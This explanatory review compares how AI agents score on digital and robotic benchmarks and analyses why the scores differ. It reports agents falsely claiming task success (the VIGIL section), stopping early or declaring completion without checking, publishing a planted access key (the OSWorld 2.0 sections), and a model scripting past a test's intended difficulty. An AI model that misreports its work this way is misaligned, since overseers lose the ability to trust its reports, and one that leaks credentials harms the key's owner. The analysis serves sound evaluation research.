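*FoveaWAM* (2026) introduces OnTimeBench, in which the scene keeps moving while the model computes. Its 14 tasks include catching a rolling object, putting something into a moving container and guiding a wand along a rotating wire without touching it. Targets move at 0.03 to 1.14 metres a second. In one example, a ball rolls 18 cm during the 200 milliseconds a model takes to respond, whereas in a simulator that waits for the model, the ball would not move during that time.

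OnTimeBench has no single decision rate, because each model runs at its own speed. The robot follows the previous batch of commands until the new batch is ready, then skips the new commands that are already out of date:

commands skipped = thinking time ÷ time per command, rounded up

RoboDojo's arm software, for example, executes 25 commands a second, or one every 40 milliseconds. At that rate, a model that takes 200 milliseconds would lose the first five commands of each batch. PUMA, a robot model described in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (2026), takes 103.7 milliseconds per step and would lose three. A general-purpose model that takes five seconds would lose 125, probably the whole batch.

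How much a delay matters also depends on how fast things move. In *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026), which adds moving targets to 40 existing robot tasks, the fastest targets travel 9 cm a second, so they move less than 2 cm during a 200-millisecond delay but 45 cm during a five-second one.

A benchmark can account for a model's thinking time without running in real time. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) adapts RoboTwin, a simulator that normally pauses while the model thinks, by making each decision available only after a delay in simulated time. ReflexBench, from *Reflex* (2026), measures how long a model actually takes and converts that into a delay in the simulation. With either method, a slow simulator doesn't give the model extra time to think.

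Dong and colleagues report two comparisons between paused and running worlds. In RT-Safe, agents completed about as many tasks with the world running (94.1%) as with it paused (91.3%), but they had 12.3 times as many collisions. The share of attempts they finished without a safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. Counting only completed tasks would have hidden this drop in safety. In Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with the world paused and 17 in real time. The second result is weaker evidence because the difference is only six tasks.

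### Messages and moving pop-ups in OSWorld 2.0

In OSWorld 2.0, new messages arrive during ten tasks, and the screen changes on its own during six. In one of the ten, the agent acts as an accountant who fills in purchase orders according to a manager's rules in a team chat. While the agent reads the requests, the manager allows an exception for a camera. Later she raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Notifications appear in the corner of the screen, but the agent has to open the messages, work out which entries are now wrong and correct them. Speed is of little use here because the new rules stay in the chat.

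Speed matters in a hotel-booking task where a pop-up offer drifts around the screen and covers the search results. The agent finds the Close button in its screenshot and clicks that spot, but the button has moved by then. The OSWorld 2.0 paper calls some tasks of this kind structurally impossible for agents that work from single screenshots. That seems too strong, at least for the hotel task, because the paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout.

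| Model | Tasks with new messages (10) | Tasks with a changing screen (6) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 completed | 2 completed | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 completed | 3 completed | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 completed | 0 completed | 9.3% |

The two stronger models completed a larger share of these tasks than of the benchmark as a whole, but their partial credit was slightly below average on tasks where messages arrived. Groups of ten and six tasks are too small to settle how much a changing environment hurts performance. Some successes also avoided the difficulty of reacting to changes. In a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, GPT-5.5 passed by writing a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, so the model never had to react from one screenshot to the next.

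### Mistakes an agent can and can't undo

In both settings, researchers can restore the starting state between attempts, but the agent usually can't, so the work needed to reverse a mistake matters during an attempt.

Undoing a mistake on a computer often takes a single action, such as pressing Ctrl+Z in a document or the Back button in a browser. In a room, an agent that drops a mug has to find it, walk to it and pick it up again. If the mug was full, it also has to clean up the spill, which may be impossible with the actions the benchmark allows. Even putting an object back where it was takes another successful grasp.

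Other people and objects can also block the way. *4DSynth* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation benchmark of 333 tasks in which simulated people run or dance along fixed paths. They can push the agent but can't be pushed. After each plan, the agent learns which of its actions the simulator carried out and whether something blocked its movement, and it can pause to let someone pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro still touched obstacles an average of 19 times per attempt, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B 39 times. Some of these contacts would hurt someone in a real home. In the simulator, an agent can recover from most of them by turning and trying again, but this uses up some of its 150 allowed actions.

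Digital actions can be permanent too. Once an email reaches its recipient, the sender can only send a correction. In an OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to publish a machine-learning project on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The researchers had planted an access key in one file. The agent saw the key, published the file anyway and received the full score. On a real site, deleting the file might not be enough, because someone could already have copied the key. Its owner would have to cancel the key.

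A separate safety check caught the published key, but it didn't lower the task score. Without such a check, a permanent mistake has no consequences for the agent, because the researchers reset the machine afterwards. Agents also did little to repair mistakes, with recovery and repair together making up less than 7% of each model's activity in OSWorld 2.0.

### Finishing a task and reporting it in VIGIL

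Websites often confirm that an action worked, for instance with a message that an order has gone through. EmbodiedBench returns similar text, and GPT-4o scored 10 points lower on EB-ALFRED without it. An agent that receives such messages can report success by repeating them. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that removes these messages to test whether agents can judge for themselves when they have finished.

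VIGIL, published in May 2026, has 1,000 episodes in simulated AI2-THOR houses, 125 for each of eight task types. The tasks range in difficulty from clicking on an object in view to clearing an obstacle before using something behind it. At each step the agent receives one first-person RGB image. It has no map and isn't told its position or whether its last action worked. It keeps up to 20 turns of text history, but no earlier images. It can move, look up or down, act on a point in the image, or end the episode with a report.

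The report contains a short explanation and one of eight labels, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed". The agent has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the type of task, and the benchmark never submits a report on its behalf. A program then computes two scores, world completion W and benchmark success B:

W = 1[s_T ⊨ G]

B = 1[s_T ⊨ G ∧ a_T = report ∧ match(report, s_T)]

Here s_T is the final state of the house, G is the goal and a_T is the agent's last action. ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and 1[…] equals 1 if everything in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. W therefore measures only whether the agent reached the goal, while B also requires a correct report. The table applies both scores to the task of opening a fridge.

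| How the episode ends | W | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge open, agent reports "success" | 1 | 1 |
| Fridge open, agent runs out of steps without a report | 1 | 0 |
| Fridge open, agent reports "fail" | 1 | 0 |
| Fridge closed, agent reports "success" | 0 | 0 |
| Fridge closed, agent reports "fail" | 0 | 0 |

An agent that admits failure therefore scores no higher than one that falsely claims success. In one type of task, the agent only has to look at an object and report its condition, and W requires the object to be in view at the end. When asked whether a microwave was open or closed, Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from it and then correctly reported "closed", but scored 0 on both measures.

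Chen and colleagues compared 20 models on 1,000 episodes each. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open-weight InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, with W at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%.

| Episodes out of 1,000 | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached (W) | 404 | 399 |
| Goal reached and correctly reported (B) | 371 | 174 |
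| Goal reached, no report | 17 | 201 |
| Goal reached, wrong report | 16 | 24 |
| False claims of success | 353 | 49 |

Doubao reported success on 92% of the goals it reached, and InternVL on only 44%. After reaching the goal, InternVL mostly kept walking around until it ran out of steps. A benchmark that checked only the state of the house would have given the two models equal scores.

The last row makes Doubao look less reliable than its B score suggests. It falsely claimed success almost as often as it correctly reported a finished task, and in 88% of those false claims it had made no progress at all. B doesn't penalise false claims, so it favours models that report readily. In some situations, someone who relies on a robot's reports might prefer InternVL's lack of them. Claude Sonnet 4 is a more extreme case, with W and B only 4.1 points apart but false claims of success in 650 episodes.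 A small gap between the scores can therefore mean either that a model reports well or that it reports constantly and rarely reaches the goal.

Chen and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if every episode had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, while Doubao's would have fallen to 28.6%. Much of InternVL's problem was therefore that it didn't report at all. The calculation doesn't show why, for example whether InternVL failed to detect that the task was complete or handled the reporting rule badly. The rule clearly caused trouble for RoboBrain2.5-4B, which scored 0% on reporting whether objects were open, closed, on or off because it never used those labels.

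The prompt's wording probably isn't the main cause. The prompt normally warns agents not to claim success just because a result looks plausible, which could discourage a cautious model from reporting. Without the warnings, B changed by at most 4.8 points across 20 open-weight models and settings, and InternVL failed to report slightly more often.

### Restoring some of the feedback

An agent that keeps walking into furniture may run out of steps before it can report. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues told ten models after each action whether an object was too far away to use and whether something had blocked the agent's path. A real robot could get similar information from its own sensors. The feedback did not show whether the task was complete.

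| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

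All changes are in percentage points. Gemini and Doubao reached more goals and reported nearly all of the extra ones. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in B than in W, and far fewer of its episodes ended without a report. For this model, wasted steps probably explained many of the missing reports. Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer false claims but often gave no report instead, so its B hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that better execution doesn't automatically lead to better reporting. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 support this, although both models made only small gains in W. InternVL is a weaker example because it reached no more goals than before, even though the signals reduced its blocked moves from about 12 to 7 per episode. Its result can't show how it would report if it acted more competently.

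### Impossible tasks and stopping too early

Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature that the program has dropped or never had. Xie and colleagues took these tasks from real users' requests. An agent earns the full point on them by ending with FAIL instead of DONE, whereas in VIGIL "fail" never earns credit.

Rewarding FAIL tests whether an agent can recognise an impossible task, which is useful because an assistant shouldn't spend an hour looking for a menu item that doesn't exist. But an agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1% (30 of 369 tasks), more than most models achieved in the 2024 tests. Scoring the impossible tasks separately, and counting the possible tasks that the agent wrongly gave up on, would distinguish good judgement from giving up.

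On possible tasks, OSWorld's score is closer to W than to B. An agent that finishes the work but never declares DONE can still pass when it reaches the step limit, as long as it hasn't spoiled the result. InternVL's tendency to continue after succeeding would therefore lower its score less under OSWorld's rules.

In OSWorld 2.0, agents stopped too early more often than they ran out of steps or time. The analysis found premature stopping or a false claim of completion in 75% to 83% of runs, depending on the model, though this broad category includes stopping without checking the result properly. Running out of steps or time seriously limited GPT-5.5 in only one of its 108 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 26.

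Sometimes an agent should pause and ask the user for something before it continues. One OSWorld 2.0 task requires the agent to complete an application for a visa document and check for problems before submitting it. The applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate, and checked it before submitting the application. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking.

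## How general-purpose models score in the two settings

Most benchmarks cover only one setting, so a model's website and household scores usually come from different teams with different harnesses, which makes them hard to compare. *Visual Agent Bench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by testing the same models on 746 tasks in five environments. In two, the agent had a body and either did chores in a simulated home or gathered items and fought monsters in the game Minecraft. In the third it used Android phone apps, and in the fourth it worked on 165 cleaned-up WebArena tasks. In the fifth it edited the code that controls a web page's appearance to match a target design.

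| Model | Household | Minecraft | Phone | Web | Page design | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 55.2% | 31.9% | 18.2% | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4V | 36.5% | 47.4% | 26.9% | 18.8% | 29.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.3% | 56.0% | 31.1% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.2% | 30.2% | 22.7% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.1% | 41.4% | 16.8% | 7.9% | 10.9% | 19.8% |

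All five models, now obsolete, did best in Minecraft, and four of them did better in the simulated home than on websites. These scores don't show that rooms were easier than web pages, because Liu and colleagues simplified the low-level control in order to test decisions rather than movement. The household agent used commands such as "grasp" and "put_inside", and its camera image had labels on the objects. In Minecraft, the agent could call ready-made scripts such as "craft", or pass a short instruction to Steve-1, a separate model that handles movement in the game. The agent also had up to 100 turns in either embodied environment but only 20 on a website.

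The web agents were also helped by numbered marks on the page elements. Removing the object labels from the household images lowered scores significantly. In the page-design tasks, the agent normally received a written description of what was wrong with the page. Without it, GPT-4o's score fell from 34.5% to 24.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 27.9% to 1.9%.

The models' ranking also changed between environments. GPT-4o-mini completed 22 more web tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 22 fewer household tasks. Even with one team running all the tests, a model's web score poorly predicted its score in the simulated home.

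### Scores on websites and desktops

When Zhou and colleagues introduced WebArena in 2023, their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. The 2024 web scores above were only a little higher, reaching at most 20.6% on a subset that was easier to score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.0% on WebArena-Pro's audio and video tasks, but those tasks are newer and different, so these figures don't form a single trend.

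OSWorld gives a better record of progress because most of its tasks stayed the same. In 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version. That is above the 72.36% that people achieved on the original tasks, though some of their failures may have come from faults that the repaired version fixed. The best 2024 score also came from a model that read the accessibility tree. Still, repairs to the tasks could not plausibly explain a rise from 12% to more than 80%.

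The same model completed only 20.6% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 at best, with maximum reasoning and batched actions. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%, but used less than a fifth as many tokens. Completion fell almost to zero on the longest tasks. The new tasks are longer than those in the original OSWorld and involve more programs, with an average of 2.44 applications or websites each, compared with 1.35.

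Claude Opus 4.8's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 54.8%, much higher than its completion rate. One might suppose that it usually does nearly everything right and then slips on one detail. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. The average task has 27.25 checkpoints. If an agent passed each checkpoint with probability p, independently of the others, it would complete a task with probability p²⁷·²⁵. A completion rate of 20.6% would then require

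p = 0.206^(1 ÷ 27.25) ≈ 0.94

and the partial score would be about 94%. The actual partial score is much lower, so the failures must cluster: in many tasks, the agent misses a large share of the checkpoints together. That fits the paper's account of agents that overlook a constraint or a new message and then do the rest of the work on a wrong assumption.

OSWorld 2.0 has no human success rate to compare with these scores. Two people completed each task while checking it, and the researchers removed unworkable tasks, so skilled people can do them all, given time. The June scores probably understate what AI can do now, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later.

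### General models as robot controllers

In autumn 2026, several groups connected general models to simulated robots without training the models for this. In the RoboDojo test by Zhang and colleagues, for example, GPT-6 Astra itself chose the positions of two robot hands. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports results for the same model on RoboDojo and 11 other benchmarks, with more preparation and time.

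Three further studies compared several models. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RoboColiseum, which separately scores instruction following, spatial reasoning, general handling of objects, and robustness to changes such as poor images. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot picks up the object that the instruction names, in scenes that differ from its training tasks. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had agents use a robot arm to carry out science experiments, such as measuring the focal length of a lens.

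| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it sends | Test size per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Three colour images, state of both arms, steps left; no depth | Target poses for one or both hands | 42 tasks, 50 attempts each |
| RoboColiseum | Colour images, robot state, noisy depth on request | Candidate hand movements, which software checks before one runs | One attempt per test case |
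| ManipScope | Images, robot state, feedback from tools | Calls to robot-control tools, up to 120 | 48 scenes, 5 attempts each |
| EmbodiedLab | Images from three cameras, their calibration, robot state | Joint positions and gripper commands, through code | 35 experiments |

The harnesses also differ in how much they tell the model about the task. Zhang and colleagues added a description from RoboDojo's wiki that explains each task and its scoring. They kept all the earlier text in the model's context but only the images from the last two turns, and allowed 100 model calls per attempt. Huang and colleagues used the original instructions without extra advice, though their harness also gave the model the gripper's dimensions and the cameras' positions. EmbodiedLab gives the agent a goal and the rules but no method, and lets it write its own tools. The agent succeeds only if its answer is accurate,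 its evidence is valid and it has put the bench back in order.

The next table gives the results. RoboColiseum awards partial credit for the steps of a task, so its figures are not success rates. The other three benchmarks count only complete successes.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best model trained for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, average of five task groups | 22.48% | not tested | DM0.5, 19.34% |
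| RoboColiseum, average of four tracks | 75.99 | 76.28 | Paimon, 77.54 |
| ManipScope, average of six task families | 76.35% | 62.76% | G0.5, 42.30% |
| EmbodiedLab, all experiments | 35.7% | 41.4% | not tested |

Astra's ManipScope average corresponds to 185 successes in 240 attempts. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had 183 successes but averaged 285 seconds per attempt instead of 730.

Most general-purpose models still do poorly on embodied tasks. On RoboDojo, DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.92% of its 420 attempts, compared with 0.88% for GPT-5.5. On EmbodiedLab, four of the seven models completed fewer than 9% of the experiments. Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 71 of its 240 ManipScope attempts, or about 30%.

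### Astra against models trained for robots

In the table, a general model narrowly beats a robot-trained one on RoboDojo, falls just short on RoboColiseum and wins easily on ManipScope. The results differ partly because the opponents differ. Astra's overall score is higher than that of DM0.5, a vision-language-action model, on all three benchmarks. On RoboColiseum, DM0.5 scored 70.76, five points below Astra. On ManipScope, it averaged 34.14% over 100 attempts per scene.

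The rest comes from what the tasks require. RoboDojo's five groups show this most clearly.

| RoboDojo group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.00% | 2.08% |

DM0.5 did better in three of the five groups. Astra's overall lead depends on the open-ended tasks, for which RoboDojo supplies no demonstrations for a robot model to learn from. Without that group, the averages would be 20.4% for Astra and 23.7% for DM0.5. Leaving the group out would make sense if the robot's owner expects only tasks that someone has demonstrated. A household robot seems likely to face other tasks too, so RoboDojo is right to include the group, but Astra's overall lead doesn't show that it moves a robot's hands better.

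Scores on individual tasks differ even more. Astra succeeded 40% of the time on a task that involves solving an equation, which no robot-trained model on the leaderboard ever completed. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best robot-trained model, and it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time. In one task based on a tile game, Astra could pick out the matching tile but never completed the task, while the best robot-trained model completed it 90% of the time.

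RoboColiseum shows the same split. Astra scored 99.35 for following instructions, nearly ten points above Paimon. For general manipulation, Astra scored 45.86 and Paimon scored 66.13. All four general models scored below every listed robot-trained model on general manipulation. They also all scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps.

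Astra's lead is biggest on ManipScope because the benchmark mostly tests which object the robot chooses. The robot-trained models learned from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks. Many ManipScope scenes build on RoboTwin's block tasks, each of which has a single fixed goal, so a model can succeed in training without using the instruction to tell the blocks apart. To check whether the models had learned to ignore the instruction, Li and colleagues repeated the same starting scene several times and named a different target object each time.

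| System | Scenes in which it moved the right object every time |
|---|---|
| Ten robot-trained models together | 3.9% of 1,000 |
| Choosing an object at random each time | 16% (expected) |
| GPT-6 agent | 88% of 50 |

The robot models did worse than random choice because they moved the same object in 68% of the scenes, whatever the instruction asked for. Most of them could physically do the work. Nine of the ten models completed at least nine of the ten related training tasks in at least 70% of attempts.

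Li and colleagues then let a general agent choose the object while DM0.5 moved the arm. In three scenes, the combination followed every instruction in 7, 6 and 3 out of 10 starting states, while DM0.5 alone did so in none. The test was small, but it supports the view that DM0.5's main problem in these scenes was choosing the object rather than grasping it. The result also applies only to models with this particular training. Two of the ten models, trained on the same demonstrations, often followed instructions about colour.

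### Physical work and the rest of the task

EmbodiedLab includes no robot-trained models, but it does separate physical skill from reasoning. In five of the 35 experiments, Gao and colleagues varied which parts of the work the agent had to do.

| Help the agent received | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The method and formulas | 20% | 0% | 0% |
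| Software that performed every physical operation | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 40% |

Knowing the method made no difference when the agent had to do the physical work itself. When that work was done for it, even a model that had failed every attempt could usually plan the experiment and read the instruments, but all three models did worse when they also had the method. Gao and colleagues report that the agents followed the steps too rigidly, for example by reading a pointer before the tray had stopped moving.

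Giving agents exact depth and software that plans collision-free movements changed success rates by at most 10 points across the benchmark. Most of the weaker agents' failures came from contact with objects: grasps slipped, parts tipped over or the gripper missed a key.

The stronger agents often failed later in a run, for less physical reasons. In about half of their failed runs, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took enough readings but then misread a digit, submitted an inaccurate result or left the equipment out of place. Five of the 35 experiments ask for the best design the equipment allows, such as a bridge that carries the most weight. These tasks require agents to compare designs, but in 80% of the runs they measured one at most. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 30% of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 10%. OSWorld 2.0 agents also finished desktop tasks too soon, without checking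 the result properly.

### 22% and 82% on the same benchmark

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports an 81.9% success rate for Astra on RoboDojo, nearly four times what Zhang and colleagues found for the same model. Two changes account for most of the difference.

First, Astra prepared for each task by studying the demonstrations that robot models normally train on, then writing itself a package of notes, example movements, pictures and reusable code. The researchers froze the package before testing and didn't change the model's weights. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model learns from material it reads instead of from further training. Second, the robot could take up to ten times the official number of steps. An attempt that passed the official limit continued without a reset, so any spilled liquid or fallen blocks stayed where they were.

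The extra steps mattered most. With the package but only the standard number of steps, success was roughly 27%, about a third as high. The longer limit let Astra finish about three quarters of the attempts it had not completed in time, so many of its early failures were recoverable, which the strict limit had hidden. But recovery was slow. The simulator waits while Astra computes, and although RoboDojo's standard limits allow only 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the extended limit, an attempt took more than three hours.

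The two studies' findings on demonstrations also seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on 340 combinations of task and layout, with and without one example of the same task in a different layout.

| Example provided | Successes out of 340 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 22.9% |
| Images with hand positions | 61 | 17.9% |
| Description in text | 44 | 12.9% |

This may be because Astra copied positions from the example even though the objects were in different places. The packages in the other study drew on many demonstrations and contained code for adapting a stored movement to a new scene, so the two findings could both be right. On four tasks in SIMPLE, a benchmark for humanoid robots, a package raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% without additional steps.

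The packages helped less where the demonstrations didn't match the test. RoboDojo's open-ended tasks have no demonstrations, so Astra used a package based on the other four groups. With the packages and the longer limit, Astra did worst on the open-ended tasks, which had been its second-best group in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Astra does outperform robot models on unfamiliar tasks, but preparation mainly improves its results on familiar ones.

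Astra scored nearly perfectly on other benchmarks with plenty of relevant demonstrations, including over 95% on the LIBERO family of tabletop tasks. Its success rate was the lowest of all 12 settings on LHPR-VLN, a test of long routes through buildings, and extra steps helped only modestly.

The 81.9% result isn't comparable with the public RoboDojo leaderboard, because it used ten times as many steps as the robot-trained models were given. The same team's official entry, which combines Astra's preparation with the robot model π₀.₅, succeeded 49.17% of the time, still more than twice DM0.5's rate. In a related experiment, the success rate was 29.67% with preparation alone and 54.17% when Astra also reviewed π₀.₅'s proposed movements. Preparation and review together used about 7.5 times as many tokens as Astra working without preparation or review.

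Astra's score differs between the studies even without demonstrations or extra steps, at 22.48% in one and 15.56% in the other. Both studies gave Astra colour images and the robot's state, and had it choose one hand target at a time. The 7-point difference between the two harnesses is more than twice Astra's 3-point lead over DM0.5, so a modest change in the harness could reverse the two models' order on the leaderboard.

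### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

The studies disagree about which general model controls a robot best. Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher score on RoboColiseum and EmbodiedLab, and GPT-6 Astra on ManipScope. Only the ManipScope difference is large enough to take seriously. Astra succeeded in 36 more attempts out of 240, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about

√(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 240 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.041

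or 4.1 points, compared with an actual gap of 15. GPT-6 Astra received differently worded instructions from Claude in 84 of the attempts, but this probably isn't the reason for its lead, because GPT-6.2 Astra had the same wording as Claude and did almost as well as its predecessor.

Claude's lead is 0.29 points on RoboColiseum, with one attempt per test case, and about two experiments out of 35 on EmbodiedLab. On EmbodiedLab, Astra did better on basic experiments (50.0% to Claude's 38.9%), while Claude did better on advanced ones (50.0% to Astra's 25.0%), where the agent has to use earlier readings to decide what to measure next. This could reflect a real difference in planning, but there were only 12 advanced experiments.

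An overall score can also hide a weakness that matters in practice. On RoboColiseum's instruction-following tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same with clear images, at 0.96 and 0.97. When Huang and colleagues added noise, blocked part of the lens or dropped some frames, Sol's score fell to 0.18 and Claude's to 0.76.

Gemini 4 Argon's results look even less consistent, with 66.86 on RoboColiseum and 29.58% on ManipScope. The scoring rules partly explain the gap, because a robot that picks up the right object but doesn't put it in the right place can earn partial credit on RoboColiseum but none on ManipScope. Argon also ran on RoboColiseum at a medium reasoning setting because its answers were too slow for the full test, while the other three models used a high setting.

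The harness also affects these results. Huang and colleagues ran Astra on ten tasks, removing one part of their harness at a time. With the full harness, Astra completed nine tasks. Without the description of the gripper, it completed seven, and the average time per task rose from 33 to 68 minutes. Without depth, it completed eight. A change of one or two tasks out of ten could easily be chance, but the doubling in time without the gripper description suggests that Astra failed many more grasps before one succeeded.

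### Clicking on objects in VIGIL

Controlling an arm involves much more than pointing at the right object, but one task in VIGIL, the benchmark in AI2-THOR houses that requires a final report, tests pointing alone. The agent sees a 640 × 480 image from its own viewpoint, with the target in view and within reach. It has five steps to click on the object named in the instruction. The task is close to clicking an icon on a desktop, except that the target is an object in a simulated house, such as an egg on a kitchen counter. Chen and colleagues ran 125 episodes with each model.

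| Model | Clicked the right object |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.2% |
| RoboBrain2.5-4B | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% |

GPT-5.4 clicked the right object in 38 episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 115. GPT-5.4 can probably recognise household objects but seems to have trouble turning a name such as "the egg" into click coordinates. When asked to report whether a visible object was open, closed, on or off, it succeeded 72.0% of the time. In the search episodes, which didn't require clicking, it found hidden objects and reported them correctly 62.4% of the time.

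The coordinate format could be responsible. VIGIL's harness normally expects a pixel position, but it tells some models to give both coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A model trained on one format may slip into it even when the prompt asks for the other. Take an egg at pixel (160, 120). On the 1,000-point scale its position is

(160 ÷ 640 × 1,000, 120 ÷ 480 × 1,000) = (250, 250)

If the harness reads those numbers as pixels, the click lands 90 pixels too far to the right and 130 too low. A click meant for any object in the lower half of the image would fall outside it. The score wouldn't fall to zero, because a misplaced click may still hit an object that fills much of the view, such as a fridge or a television.

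The paper doesn't list which models received which format, so this explanation is a guess. RoboBrain2.5-4B's score is consistent with it, since the model is tiny by current standards but its developers trained it for robotics, which often involves pointing at objects in images. The simplest check would be to run GPT-5.4 on the same 125 episodes with each format and compare the scores.

Desktop scores can't settle the question because they don't isolate clicking accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely missed in VIGIL, yet in both harnesses it failed more than half of the WebArena-Pro tasks that had no audio or video. Agents fail on websites for many reasons besides a missed click. A model can also click badly and still do well on desktop tasks if it works through code, which requires little pointing. GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.4, did much of its OSWorld 2.0 work through code. A fair comparison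 would test the same model on single clicks in screenshots and in camera images, with one coordinate format and targets of similar size.

### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

Whether models score higher on digital or physical tasks depends on which benchmarks are compared, so the gap between one pair of scores doesn't measure the distance between AI's digital and physical abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-6 Astra scored 22.48% on RoboDojo, which puts the digital score 61 points higher. With OSWorld 2.0 and ManipScope instead, the scores are 20.6% and 77.08%, and the physical score is 56 points higher.

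A success rate is an average over a particular list of tasks:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where pᵢ is the agent's chance of completing task i and wᵢ is that task's share of the total. The designers choose the tasks and the shares, and no common scale of difficulty connects one list to another. If RoboDojo had contained only its generalization and open-ended groups, Astra would have scored 30.8%. With only precision and long tasks it would have scored 6.1%. Both would be accurate results for the same model in the same simulator.

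Scores depend as much on the rules for an attempt as on the tasks. Astra's RoboDojo score rose from 22% to 82% with preparation and a longer step limit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 when only fully completed tasks count but 54.8% when partial work counts. A human baseline would show how hard each benchmark's tasks are for people, but the reported robot comparisons are between general-purpose models and robot-trained ones, and don't include a person operating the same arm through the same cameras.

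Subtracting one score from another makes sense within one benchmark when only one thing changes. Astra and GPT-5.5 had the same RoboDojo tasks, tool and limits, so the 21.6-point gap between their scores reflects a difference between the models, at least with that harness.

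## What a score shows about capability

Comparing two models on one benchmark shows which did better on those tasks. Someone choosing a model usually wants to know something broader, such as whether one that completes 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified could take over ordinary office work. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The check measures the goal. An attempt passes if the agent did what the instruction asked, and only then.
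2. The interface neither does the work for the agent nor blocks it.
3. The tasks and the conditions resemble real use.
4. Results in the benchmark's environment carry over to real websites, computers or robots.

Most of these premises can be wrong in ways that either overstate or understate an agent's capability. A lenient check or a very helpful interface makes an agent look more capable than it is, while a strict check or an awkward interface makes it look less capable.

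### Whether the check measures the goal

WebShop scores purchases using a hidden list of each product's attributes. Yao and colleagues made the list by extracting distinctive two-word phrases from product titles and descriptions, so it can miss a property that a seller worded unusually. Suppose a shopper asks for a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker in black and blue within a price limit. The agent buys a shoe that meets every requirement, but the seller wrote that it "keeps feet dry in a storm", and the list doesn't include waterproofing among its attributes. The score is 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the purchase counts as a failure although the shopper would be satisfied.

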